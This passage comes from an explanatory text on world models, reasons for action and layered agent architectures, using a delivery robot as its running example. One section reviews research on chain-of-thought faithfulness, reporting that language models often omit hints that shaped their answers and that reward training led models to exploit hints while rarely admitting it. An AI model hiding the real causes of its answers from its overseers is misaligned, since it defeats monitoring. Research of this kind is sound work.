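If the true probability is 0.5, any estimate between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.5, so an error limit above 0.5 rules nothing out. The theorem therefore gives no information here about agents whose goals have a depth of two. At a depth of 101, an agent that does nearly as well as possible must have a good estimate of the probability. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must be just as accurate if it maintains that rate on goals about nine times as deep.

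### Reading a probability off a robot's choices

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the delivery robot's building has an automatic door that opens on 70% of button presses. An observer who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left now and then have the door open at most k times in ten presses, or turn right now and then have it open more than k times in ten. The robot must press the button ten times either way, and its first turn commits it to one of the bets.

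The observer asks what the robot would do for k = 0, then k = 1, and so on. When k is small, "more than k" is the better bet, so a perfect robot turns right. The chance of at most six openings is about 35%, and of at most seven about 62%, so the robot still turns right at k = 6 and first turns left at k = 7. The observer divides seven by ten and estimates P as 0.7, without having watched the door. In general the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from the number of attempts multiplied by P. More attempts therefore give a finer estimate. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first turn takes one.

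An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but only when the two bets are close. With a δ of 0.1, it must still switch at seven in this example. With a δ of 0.5, it might switch at six, seven or eight, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The robot's failure rate rules out switching at three, because that bet's success rate would be far below the best available. The observer can build a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

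This is why repeated sensing can't replace a model here. Sensors can detect whether the door is open now, but not how many of the next ten presses will work, and the robot has to turn left or right before it makes any of them.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on trained agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, using ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices between goals. For the agents with the most training, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.032 with goals up to depth 100. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

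For the least trained agents, the average error stayed at about 0.155 however deep the goals became. This is as one would expect, because each agent planned with an explicit world model it had built from its experience. Deeper goals could only help the procedure recover that model more exactly, and the model itself was wrong. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment does show that an observer can recover a model from behaviour. But the experimenters already knew that each agent had a model, so the experiment does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one anyway. The paper relies on the proof for that conclusion.

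### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem's bound gives no information for goals of depth one, so it leaves open whether short-sighted agents need a world model. A second theorem shows that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes do not. Such an agent can be perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", and its policy may still place no limits on any transition probability.

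Suppose the door has two buttons, and a robot that wants it open at the next step always presses the green one. If the robot is perfect, green must work at least as often as red. But green might work 90% of the time and red 10%, or green 2% and red 1%. Both might also work equally often, at any rate, in which case every choice is perfect. The proof uses this last case. For any probability between 0 and 1, it constructs a world in which all actions have the same effects, so any policy is a perfect short-sighted policy there. A short-sighted agent needs at most a ranking of its actions for each goal. The robot in the previous section that compared a stored −8 with a stored −4 was in a similar position.

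Bets on ten presses are different because they combine the same probability repeatedly. To compare a bet that the door will open at most six times with a bet that it will open more than six times, the robot needs to know roughly how often the door opens, and knowing which button is better will not help.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always observes the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

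An agent that acts partly at random can hedge between the two bets. If it chooses its first turn by tossing a fair coin and then plays as well as possible, it always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore has to require a failure rate below one half. The limit on the error also becomes looser, rising from about 0.07 to about 0.12 for an outcome with a probability of 0.5, a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 101. It still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper.

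The result also holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof have no deadline. A blind robot can wander at random until it has pressed the right button in the right place ten times, without ever noticing that it has succeeded. The robot needs knowledge only for its first turn, when it has to know the door's success rate.

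The two halves of interpretation can therefore be separated, since the blind robot has very good information about what actions would do and none about its situation. However, Cifuentes's result depends on goals that refer to the true states of the world. If they referred instead to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly while knowing nothing. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false. A delivery robot has to work quickly, so the hidden-state version offers little assurance about it.

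Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals that the agent must master. A bet on ten presses, written out in full, is a list of 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures. If the agent does not act at random, two sequences are enough. An observer can ask whether a perfect robot would rather bet on three openings in a row or on a single failure. If the door works 70% of the time, the chances are 34% and 30%, so the robot bets on the openings. The chance of four openings in a row is only 24%, so in that case it bets on the failure. These two choices show that the door's success rate is between 68% and 72%.

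### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem applies only to general agents, so it does not cover Brooks's robot, which had a handful of behaviours and did not take goals from anyone.

The theorem does not cover the delivery robot with the stored one-third rule either. Its rule would work just as well in a building where every delay is twice as long, so an observer who knew the robot's policy perfectly could not tell which of the two buildings it was made for. A narrow robot may still need a world model tailored to its one task, but this theorem does not show that.

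A general agent can also remain ignorant of rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, δ is 0.1 and the goals have a depth of 101, the limit on the error is about 0.015. This is larger than the outcome's probability, so the agent may act exactly as if the outcome never happened. Richens and colleagues note this limitation, which weakens their proposal to extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check that the agent's plans are safe, because dangerous outcomes are often rare. The assumption that the agent can always return to any earlier state also excludes accidents such as falling down the stairs and breaking.

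An agent could also avoid the theorem's conclusion at first by learning on the job, because the theorem concerns agents that are already competent when they receive a goal. A robot new to the building could press the button fifty times, count how often the door opens, and only then begin to do well. Its initial policy would fail the test, so that policy need not contain the door's success rate. But the robot would have to learn that rate before it became reliable, so learning on the job only delays the need for a world model.

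Brooks's position therefore still holds in part. A robot can do a lot with current sensor readings if its tasks are few and its mistakes are easy to correct. If it has to commit itself in advance while pursuing many different goals that take many steps, it needs information about consequences that its sensors cannot supply at the time. But Brooks objected mainly to explicit representation, and the theorem does not show that this information must be explicit.

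### Containing information and having a module

An older result illustrates how little "containing a model" can mean. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a policy without randomness, which Conant and Ashby call a model. By that definition, even a policy that takes the same action in every state, such as a robot always turning left, would count as a model.

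The 2025 theorem sets a higher standard, because an observer can use the extracted model to predict what will happen. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan or for anything else.

Suppose an engineer works out the correct first turn for every bet on the automatic door and installs the answers in the robot as a table. The robot looks up its current goal and makes the turn listed. The entry for k = 6 is "right" and the entry for k = 7 is "left", so the table contains the information that the door opens about 70% of the time, though no entry gives that figure. The robot never forecasts anything, because the engineer did the forecasting beforehand, much as the Gapps compiler dealt with goals before its robot started to move.

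The difference matters in practice when the world changes. If a repair makes the door open on 90% of presses, the engineer has to change the entries for k = 7 and k = 8 from "left" to "right" and correct every other entry where the best move depended on the door. In a robot with a separate world model and planner, the engineer could change one number. The two robots might have had identical policies before the repair, so the theorem applies equally to both and can't be used to tell them apart.

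The question is difficult partly because researchers use "world model" in several senses. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. Zhu also describes world-action models, which fall between the table and the separate module. They learn both to predict future observations and to generate actions, often with shared internal parts. Such a system can make explicit forecasts, but an engineer may be unable to remove the forecasting part without breaking the rest.

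To find out whether a trained network uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. They search for a pattern of activity that corresponds to some fact about the world, such as the position of a piece on a game board, then alter the pattern and check whether the network's actions change as if the fact had changed. Setting the delivery robot's stored probability to 0.1 and checking whether it still turns back is the same kind of test. Richens and colleagues cite work of this sort as mounting evidence that agents trained without an explicit model may learn an implicit one, and may even plan. Their own procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it works on a system whose internal details are private but cannot show whether the system uses a model when it acts.

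## Can a machine decide without giving itself reasons?

Switching off the delivery robot's screen does not change its route. The robot computes the same delays and turns back at the same blockages, but people in the corridor no longer see an explanation. A machine can therefore select actions without rationalising them, as lifts and thermostats do. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what reasons add when a system has them. Some philosophers hold that behaviour without reasons is not action. Engineers have a more practical interest, because a machine's stated reasons are good evidence of how it decides only if they influenced the decision.

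### Reasons before, during and after an action

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that a reason must cause the action it explains. He was responding to philosophers who thought that a reason only makes an action intelligible, and he challenged them to find anything other than causation that could distinguish the reason a person acted on from one she merely had.

Davidson later found a gap in his own account. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip slips. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general how a desire and a belief must cause a movement for someone to have acted for a reason. The same thing could happen to a robot.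 Suppose that predicting a long delay overheats its processor, and its restart routine happens to send it back the way it came. The prediction caused the detour, but not through the comparison that would have made it a reason for the detour.

J. David Velleman thought that something could be missing from an action even when desires caused it in the normal way. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference, answering more and more sharply, and parting in anger. He later realises that his grievances had already hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this had sharpened his words. His desires caused a decision, which caused his behaviour, but Velleman denies that he took part in it as an agent. He thinks the missing element is a motive to do what makes sense to oneself. *Practical Reflection* (1989) illustrates this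 motive with a walker on Fifth Avenue who stops when he forgets why he is walking there. Velleman argues that people want to understand what they are doing, and that they do so largely by doing things they can already explain.

A robot built on Velleman's model would compose its explanations before moving and favour routes it could explain. Removing its explanation module would therefore change its behaviour, whereas removing the ordinary delivery robot's screen would not. But intelligibility alone does not pick out good reasons, since staying in bed makes perfect sense to someone who knows he is lazy.

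Cushman argues that reasons can be useful even when people invent them afterwards. Instincts, habits and social norms contain information that planning cannot use directly. Rationalising converts some of it into explicit beliefs and desires, a process Cushman calls representational exchange. If a program examined the model-free robot's stored values (−8 for waiting at a striped shape and −4 for the detour) and concluded that striped obstacles stay put for a long time, the robot could use that belief for something new, such as warning other robots. But the low value for waiting might have come from something else, perhaps a slippery floor near the place where barriers usually stand. An invented reason is useful only if experience or evolution shaped the habit well and the rationaliser guesses correctly what shaped it.

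### Explanations from the wrong half of the brain

The best-known human evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and the right controls the left hand. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, yet he readily explained that the claw went with the chicken and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Michael Gazzaniga, who led much of this research, called the system that produces such explanations the left-brain interpreter.

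Split-brain patients do not always invent explanations for their actions. *Split-Brain*, a review of the research, describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after researchers showed the word "Texas" to his right hemisphere. His spoken commentary showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

The shovel experiment shows that a person can explain a choice fluently without access to its cause. It does not show that the choice was made without reasons, because the right hemisphere may have had a good one. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga concluded in *A Divided Mind* that each hemisphere of one split-brain patient, P.S., appeared to have mental properties that deserved to be called conscious. The division between the hemispheres is also incomplete. *Visual integration across fixation* cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere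 in view, and can respond in words or with either hand. These demonstrations involve a few unusual patients, so they do not show how often people with intact brains explain themselves wrongly.

### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested 120 people without brain injuries. Each person looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when every later claim of detection is included. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

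Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces people had actually chosen. Some of the reasons given for swapped faces could not have been the original ones. One participant, who had picked a blonde woman, said he had chosen the face in his hand for its dark hair. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so people sometimes gave their real reason even after the swap.

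In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the trick to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two and asked for explanations. Participants failed to correct more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just marked. They were somewhat more likely to notice a reversal when their opinion was strong, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when their rating was at the end of the scale.

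Both studies counted a swap as undetected if the participant did not mention it, then or later. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice a swap but keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, they ran the experiment on a computer with 41 people, using colour photographs and eight swaps per person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which trials had been swapped, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned and seldom picked a genuine trial. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at the unreported swaps. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had still given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them.

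When 23 new participants saw black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original material, they later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. They may have failed to notice more of the swaps. But they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had reported, so poor memory explains at least part of the drop.

Grassi's results weaken the claim that people are blind to their own choices. But a participant who knowingly defends the wrong photograph still gives reasons that did not cause the choice, which is what matters for separability. A listener cannot tell from how fluent the explanation is whether the speaker has forgotten the real reason or is being polite.

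In less deceptive conditions, people explain their choices much better. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes. They estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave to each attribute, such as a home's size or kitchen quality, then asked the person to state those weights. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who had seen all of a person's choices were less accurate about the weights than the person was, which suggests that people were not merely inferring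 their reasons from their behaviour.

*People confabulate with high confidence* suggests how both sets of findings could be true. It proposes that people confidently invent reasons when little internal evidence supported their decision, but otherwise know reasonably well what drove it. Someone who has seen two faces for a few seconds has much less to remember than someone who has made 100 careful choices between flats.

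### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now commonly write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users and safety researchers can read these steps, which seem to show how the model reaches its decision. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the hint makes the model switch to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that it did in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using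 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency.

These percentages depend partly on the scoring method. Young reports that three automatic classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that invited the model to agree with someone, the classifiers matched each other hardly more often than by chance.

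Where researchers look matters even more. Many of these models produce a long working text and then a short answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked both texts for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Working text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Working text omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

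In more than half of the cases, then, a user who read only the answer would miss a cue mentioned in the working text. But the count relied on keywords, which are weak evidence that the model acknowledged the cue's influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a cue only in a final check, without the cue having shaped the reasoning. The 11.8% of cases in which neither text mentions the cue is therefore a low estimate of how often the cause goes unacknowledged.

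Training can also change a model's action without changing its stated reason. Young cites another result, in which Chen's group rewarded models for their final answers in a setting where exploiting a hint increased the reward. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### When the written steps do the work

A language model's written reasoning can help produce its decision even when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues in its subtitle that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a language model directs the delivery robot, and a note in its instructions says that the caretaker prefers the detour. The note might lead the model to write three sentences about how long barriers usually stay up, and those sentences might then lead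 it to choose the detour, even though they don't mention the caretaker. Alternatively, the model might choose the detour directly because of the note, and the sentences would have no effect on the choice.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines the difference in terms of a path from the prompt P, through the chain of thought C, to the answer A:

$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

Reasoning is faithful when the relevant information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, and it is rationalisation when that information bypasses them. The steps of a rationalisation can still agree perfectly with the answer, so the test has to show that the steps were necessary. One of the paper's measures compares how sensitive the answer is to the words of the prompt and to the words of the reasoning.

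Another approach is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them or inserting mistakes. If a model gives the same answer without its last ten steps, those steps did not determine it. An unchanged answer after someone inserts a wrong number is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Young summarises the study's main result as a large variation between tasks. The same model can depend on its written steps for one kind of question and hardly at all for another, so no single figure can describe how often an answer is fixed in advance.

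Baker and colleagues, whom Young also discusses, argue that a chain of thought may reveal dangerous behaviour even if it does not exactly mirror the internal computation. A supervisor who reads "disable the door sensor" in the robot's working text learns something useful, even if the text omits other things. The supervisor learns less from a text with nothing alarming in it.

### Asking a model how it decides

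Studies that plant hints test whether a model volunteers the cause of its answer, not whether it could state the cause if someone asked. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this ability in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, and gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and might care a lot about high ceilings and dislike floor space. Each character took whichever of two options scored higher on

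$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

where ωᵢ is the weight on attribute i and oᵢ is how much of that attribute the option has. The researchers trained the models on 50 example choices per character, without ever showing them the weights.

They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model was actually using, and asked the model in separate conversations to state them. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Untrained versions of the models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so guesses about what flat buyers usually want cannot explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

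This is good evidence that the reports and the choices have a common source, but not yet that the models inspect their own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves accurately. They found similar gains for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. But general knowledge could help more in that case, because a model's ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would like could shape both the choice and the report. A stronger test would alter the weights inside the network without giving it practice at describing them, then check whether its reports changed too.

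In the study, a correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and even a correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% unexplained.

### Programs whose reasons select the action

Designers can avoid this uncertainty by building a system that must use its stated reasons to produce the answer. In work that Young describes, Lyu and colleagues have a language model translate a question into code, which a separate program runs to get the answer. The written steps are necessary because nothing else produces the answer. But the code does not explain why the model translated the question as it did, and the method fails for open-ended questions that nobody can put into code.

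Rational-agent programs take the idea further. A programmer writes explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and each plan states the beliefs and goals under which it applies. The delivery robot might have a plan to take the east route if its goal is to deliver a parcel and it believes the corridor is closed. It takes the detour because that plan matches its current beliefs and goals. If the screen displays the plan's conditions, the message gives a reason in Davidson's sense. If the robot also has the goal of avoiding wet floors, a log of which plan ran can settle which goal led to the detour. A programmer could still break the connection between the message and the plan by writing the screen messages separately.

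Explicit beliefs also make formal verification easier. Model checking is an automatic method that explores every possible run of a system and tests a logical property on each. A conventional safety property is □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". To avoid having to model the robot's surroundings, Dennis and colleagues check a more limited property:

$$\Box\, \mathbf{B}_{agent}\, \neg\, \mathrm{bad}$$

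In this formula, B means "the agent believes that". The property is that, at every future moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening.

Dennis and colleagues' method starts by listing all the information that can reach the agent from outside, then has the checker try every combination. If the robot can receive reports on whether the corridor is closed, whether the floor is wet and whether someone is nearby, there are eight combinations at each step. The checker follows every sequence of these combinations, including ones that would never occur in a real building, and tests the agent's choices in each. In some cases it can run the agent's actual code instead of a simplified model, which is slower but removes the risk that the two differ. They applied the method to a search-and-rescue scenario, satellites and a car's adaptive cruise control.

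A successful check rules out knowingly unsafe choices, but not camera errors or a motor controller that lets the robot slide on a wet floor. Dennis and colleagues leave the control system to a separate analysis, whose results they take as given, and want any assumptions about the outside world stated openly. The check also cannot establish that a programmer chose sensible goals. Unlike any test of a language model's written reasoning, it does establish with certainty that the stated beliefs constrain the action in every case, not just those tested.

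### Finding a goal in past behaviour

A machine that began with no goals might also acquire some by explaining its own behaviour. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* describes an agent with three functions that could do this. The executor follows fixed rules. The observer records the states of the world and the executor's actions, and looks for a goal that would explain them. The adopter uses what the observer finds to change what the agent does next.

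The observer assumes that each task ends when the agent has achieved its goal. It takes the facts that were true at the end of every run, leaves out those that never change, and treats the rest as the goal. The researchers tested this on a simulated table with three blocks, which the executor stacked from 120 different starting positions. The observer concluded that the goal was to have A on B, B on C, and nothing on A. The third fact is an unavoidable side effect of the first two, which were the point of the task, and the researchers admit that their method cannot yet separate side effects from goals.

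The observer also explains individual moves, counting a move as useful if it achieved part of the goal or made a later move possible. In one run, the executor moved A from C to B, then from B to the table, then put B on C and A on B. The first move was wasted, because A could have gone straight to the table, but by the paper's definitions it has a reason, since it placed A on B, which is part of the goal. The observer's explanation is coherent and gives a pointless move a purpose, much as the patient's explanation did for the shovel.

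Adopting the goal corrects that mistake. When the researchers gave a planner the discovered goal and the learned effects of each action, it produced more efficient behaviour, without the wasted move. The goal caused this new behaviour even though it was a false explanation of the old behaviour. This is close to what Cushman describes. The executor's rules contained information about how a finished stack should look, the observer made it explicit, and the planner used it in a way that the rules could not.

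The demonstration was small and its conditions were easy, since the agent could see everything relevant, its actions always had the same effects, and it knew when a run had ended successfully. The delivery robot would be a harder case. If somebody opened an office door at the end of every recorded delivery, the observer would include the open door in the goal, and a robot that adopted that goal might not leave a parcel in a hatch. The observer would also miss the preference for speed, which does not appear in any final state. The robot would then have its own goal, but one slightly different from what its builders intended.

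### Reasons as a test of agency

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) makes reasons part of the definition of an agent. It defines an action as behaviour that has, at least potentially, two explanations, one describing the mechanism, such as nerves or circuits, and the other giving the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both.

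Hooker's example of a machine agent is a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are beginning to rust and that a mechanic told it to avoid water until it has a protective coating. If the owner can routinely have such conversations with the robot, he thinks it is rational to regard the robot as an agent, even if the owner knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. The robot does not need to have feelings. It also does not need to explain every movement of its arms, because people too act largely from habit.

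Hooker requires the reasons to be coherent. Someone who lies because it is convenient must accept the same policy for everyone, but if everyone lied for convenience, nobody would believe the lies. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and cannot explain the behaviour, so unethical behaviour is not action at all. Hooker seems to confuse explaining with justifying. "He lied because it was convenient" explains the lie and helps other people predict when he will lie again, even if his policy could not work for everyone.

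The definition also requires less of a machine than Davidson would. Hooker rejects the idea that reasons must be a special kind of cause, partly because natural causes determine the reasoning process as well. His test is whether an observer can reasonably explain the behaviour by reasons that the machine gives. The robot with a fixed left-turn rule and a separate text generator might pass this test for a while, but its owner could discover the mismatch if it said it would wait for a trolley and then turned left at one. If engineers trained the text generator on the robot's past routes, however, it might learn to give plausible reasons that always fitted what the robot did. The robot's behaviour would then give the owner no grounds for doubting those reasons, although the text would still have no effect on the wheels. Hooker could count that robot as an agent, while Davidson would say that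 it had never acted for the reasons on its screen.

Hooker requires only a potential explanation, so a robot that computes its delays would probably still qualify with its screen switched off, because an engineer could reconnect the screen and ask for one. Like the mosquito, the left-turning robot without a text generator would not qualify, even on mornings when left was the best way to go.

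## How do layered architectures divide the work?

Working out a new route takes time, and a robot must keep reacting to the people around it in the meantime, so designers have often given the fast and slow parts of the job to different modules. A layered architecture stacks these modules, usually with quick reactions at the bottom and slow deliberation at the top. According to *Hierarchical Control*, part of an online textbook at artint.info, each layer uses its own stored values, information from the layer below and commands from the layer above. In the delivery robot, the layer that chooses routes might have a stored record that workmen were in the corridor yesterday, and it might receive "blocked" from the layer below and "room 12" from the layer above.

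Designers have disagreed about which layer should hold the goal and which should make the final decision. In most of their designs, more than one layer interprets the situation.

### Belief-desire-intention software

The best-known belief-desire-intention program is the Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed at SRI International in the 1980s. Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, describes it as a response to the problems of Shakey, an earlier robot whose planner had to finish a whole plan before the robot could start moving. PRS stores beliefs, goals and a library of prepared plans separately. Ferguson (1992), in *TouringMachines*, summarises how its interpreter uses them, which amounts to a cycle:

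1. Sensor data change the beliefs.
2. The interpreter finds the plans that suit the current beliefs and goals.
3. If several plans suit, "metalevel" plans, which are plans for handling other plans, select one.
4. The selected plan becomes an intention. The interpreter carries out its next step, which may add a belief or a subgoal, and the cycle starts again.

When the delivery robot reaches the blocked corridor, its goal is to get the parcel to room 12, and it is carrying out a plan to drive there. The camera software adds the belief that the obstacle is probably a barrier. Two plans now fit the situation, waiting or taking the east route. A metalevel plan compares the delays, about eight minutes for waiting and four for the east route, and the east route becomes the new intention. The modules send each other few messages because they all use the same stores. Dennis and colleagues' verification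 method also relies on this explicit record of beliefs and goals.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that agents need intentions as well as desires, and that people commit to plans partly because they have limited time to think. Once an agent has an intention, it can focus on how to carry it out and rule out options that conflict with it. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a software design. A filter discards options incompatible with the current plan before the agent spends time evaluating them, unless an option is important enough to trigger an override.

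Suppose the robot's camera estimate wavers between 0.30 and 0.36. A robot that reconsidered at every step would turn round each time the estimate crossed one third, and might never leave the spot. A committed robot sets off east and does not reconsider. But if someone moves the trolley a moment later, the robot may still take the four-minute detour.

Anand Rao and Georgeff later formalized the theory in a logic and distinguished three degrees of commitment. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible, and an *open-minded* agent drops it if it no longer has the goal. If the recipient cancels the parcel while the robot is on its way, only the open-minded robot turns back.

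The best level of commitment depends on how fast the surroundings change. In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff compared agents in the TileWorld simulation. Agents that always finished a plan before reconsidering did well when the world changed slowly, but agents that frequently reconsidered did better when it changed fast. A programmer therefore needs to know how often obstacles move to set the robot's level of commitment, even though commitment seems to concern only how the robot decides.

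### Gat's three layers

By the end of the 1990s, three-layer designs dominated robotics. Erann Gat, who also worked on the spacecraft software described below, gave the layers the names many engineers use. The *controller* at the bottom runs fast loops, such as following a wall, and has almost no memory. The *sequencer* in the middle chooses which loops to run and tracks the task's progress. The *deliberator* at the top does slow calculations, such as planning a route.

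In Gat's own system, ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in charge and calls the deliberator only when necessary. On the delivery robot, the sequencer would hold the order for room 12. At the barrier, the controller stops the wheels and reports an obstacle. Without calling the deliberator, the sequencer then runs its procedure for blocked corridors, which uses the camera to estimate the chance of a barrier and starts the loop that turns the robot round. If the east route were closed too, the sequencer would request another route from the deliberator and keep the robot clear of people while waiting.

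Most three-layer designs, including 3T, put the planner in charge instead. Bryson considered 3T probably the dominant layered robot architecture of the time. Its planner would hold the delivery order and pass steps such as "go to the east stairs" to the middle layer, which would carry them out using prepared procedures. Bryson doubts that the planner should be in charge, and notes that 3T's developers completed several projects using only the lower two layers. Those robots had no layer that planned ahead, although their programmers had done some of the planning when they wrote the procedures.

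### TouringMachines

Gat's deliberator depends on the layers below it for information and action, whereas Innes Ferguson connected every layer directly to the sensors and motors. Ferguson's TouringMachine is a simulated vehicle that must reach a destination by a deadline, obey traffic rules and avoid collisions. Its reactive layer responds to immediate dangers, its planning layer works out and follows a route, and its modelling layer predicts what other vehicles will do and looks for conflicts between goals.

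All three layers run at once and may each propose one action per cycle, but the vehicle can perform only one. Ferguson's control rules settle the conflict at two points:

- *Censor* rules apply at the start of a cycle and remove items from a layer's sensory input. One example hides a particular obstacle from a layer because another layer is dealing with it.
- *Suppressor* rules apply at the end and remove proposed actions. For example, the reactive layer normally steers away from lane markings, but a suppressor rule blocks this if the vehicle intends to overtake.

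Layers can also send each other messages. For example, the modelling layer can give the planning layer a new task. After each action, the layer that proposed it receives a confirmation.

On the delivery robot, the reactive layer would propose stopping at the obstacle, while the planning layer, still following its old route, would propose driving on. The modelling layer might identify a trolley with someone's hands on it, predict that it will soon move, and propose waiting. The three layers would interpret the same corridor differently, and none would have authority over the others. A suppressor rule would have to determine which proposal to keep when a person is holding the trolley.

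Which layer takes priority depends on the vehicle's observations, beliefs, desires and intentions, which the suppressor rules can refer to. Ferguson stresses that neither the highest nor the lowest layer always prevails. The designer has to write the suppressor rules so that no more than one action remains. A rule that permits crossing a lane marking to overtake gives overtaking priority over staying in lane, so the control rules contain part of the vehicle's goals. Making the vehicle more cautious would mean changing the control rules as well as the layers.

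Ferguson tested the design only in simulation, where the vehicles' sensors reported the name, type, position and speed of every object within range. The layers could still predict different behavior for the same object, but they never had to identify it from an unclear image. On a delivery robot with a real camera, the layers could also identify the same object differently.

### Pineda's levels of cognition

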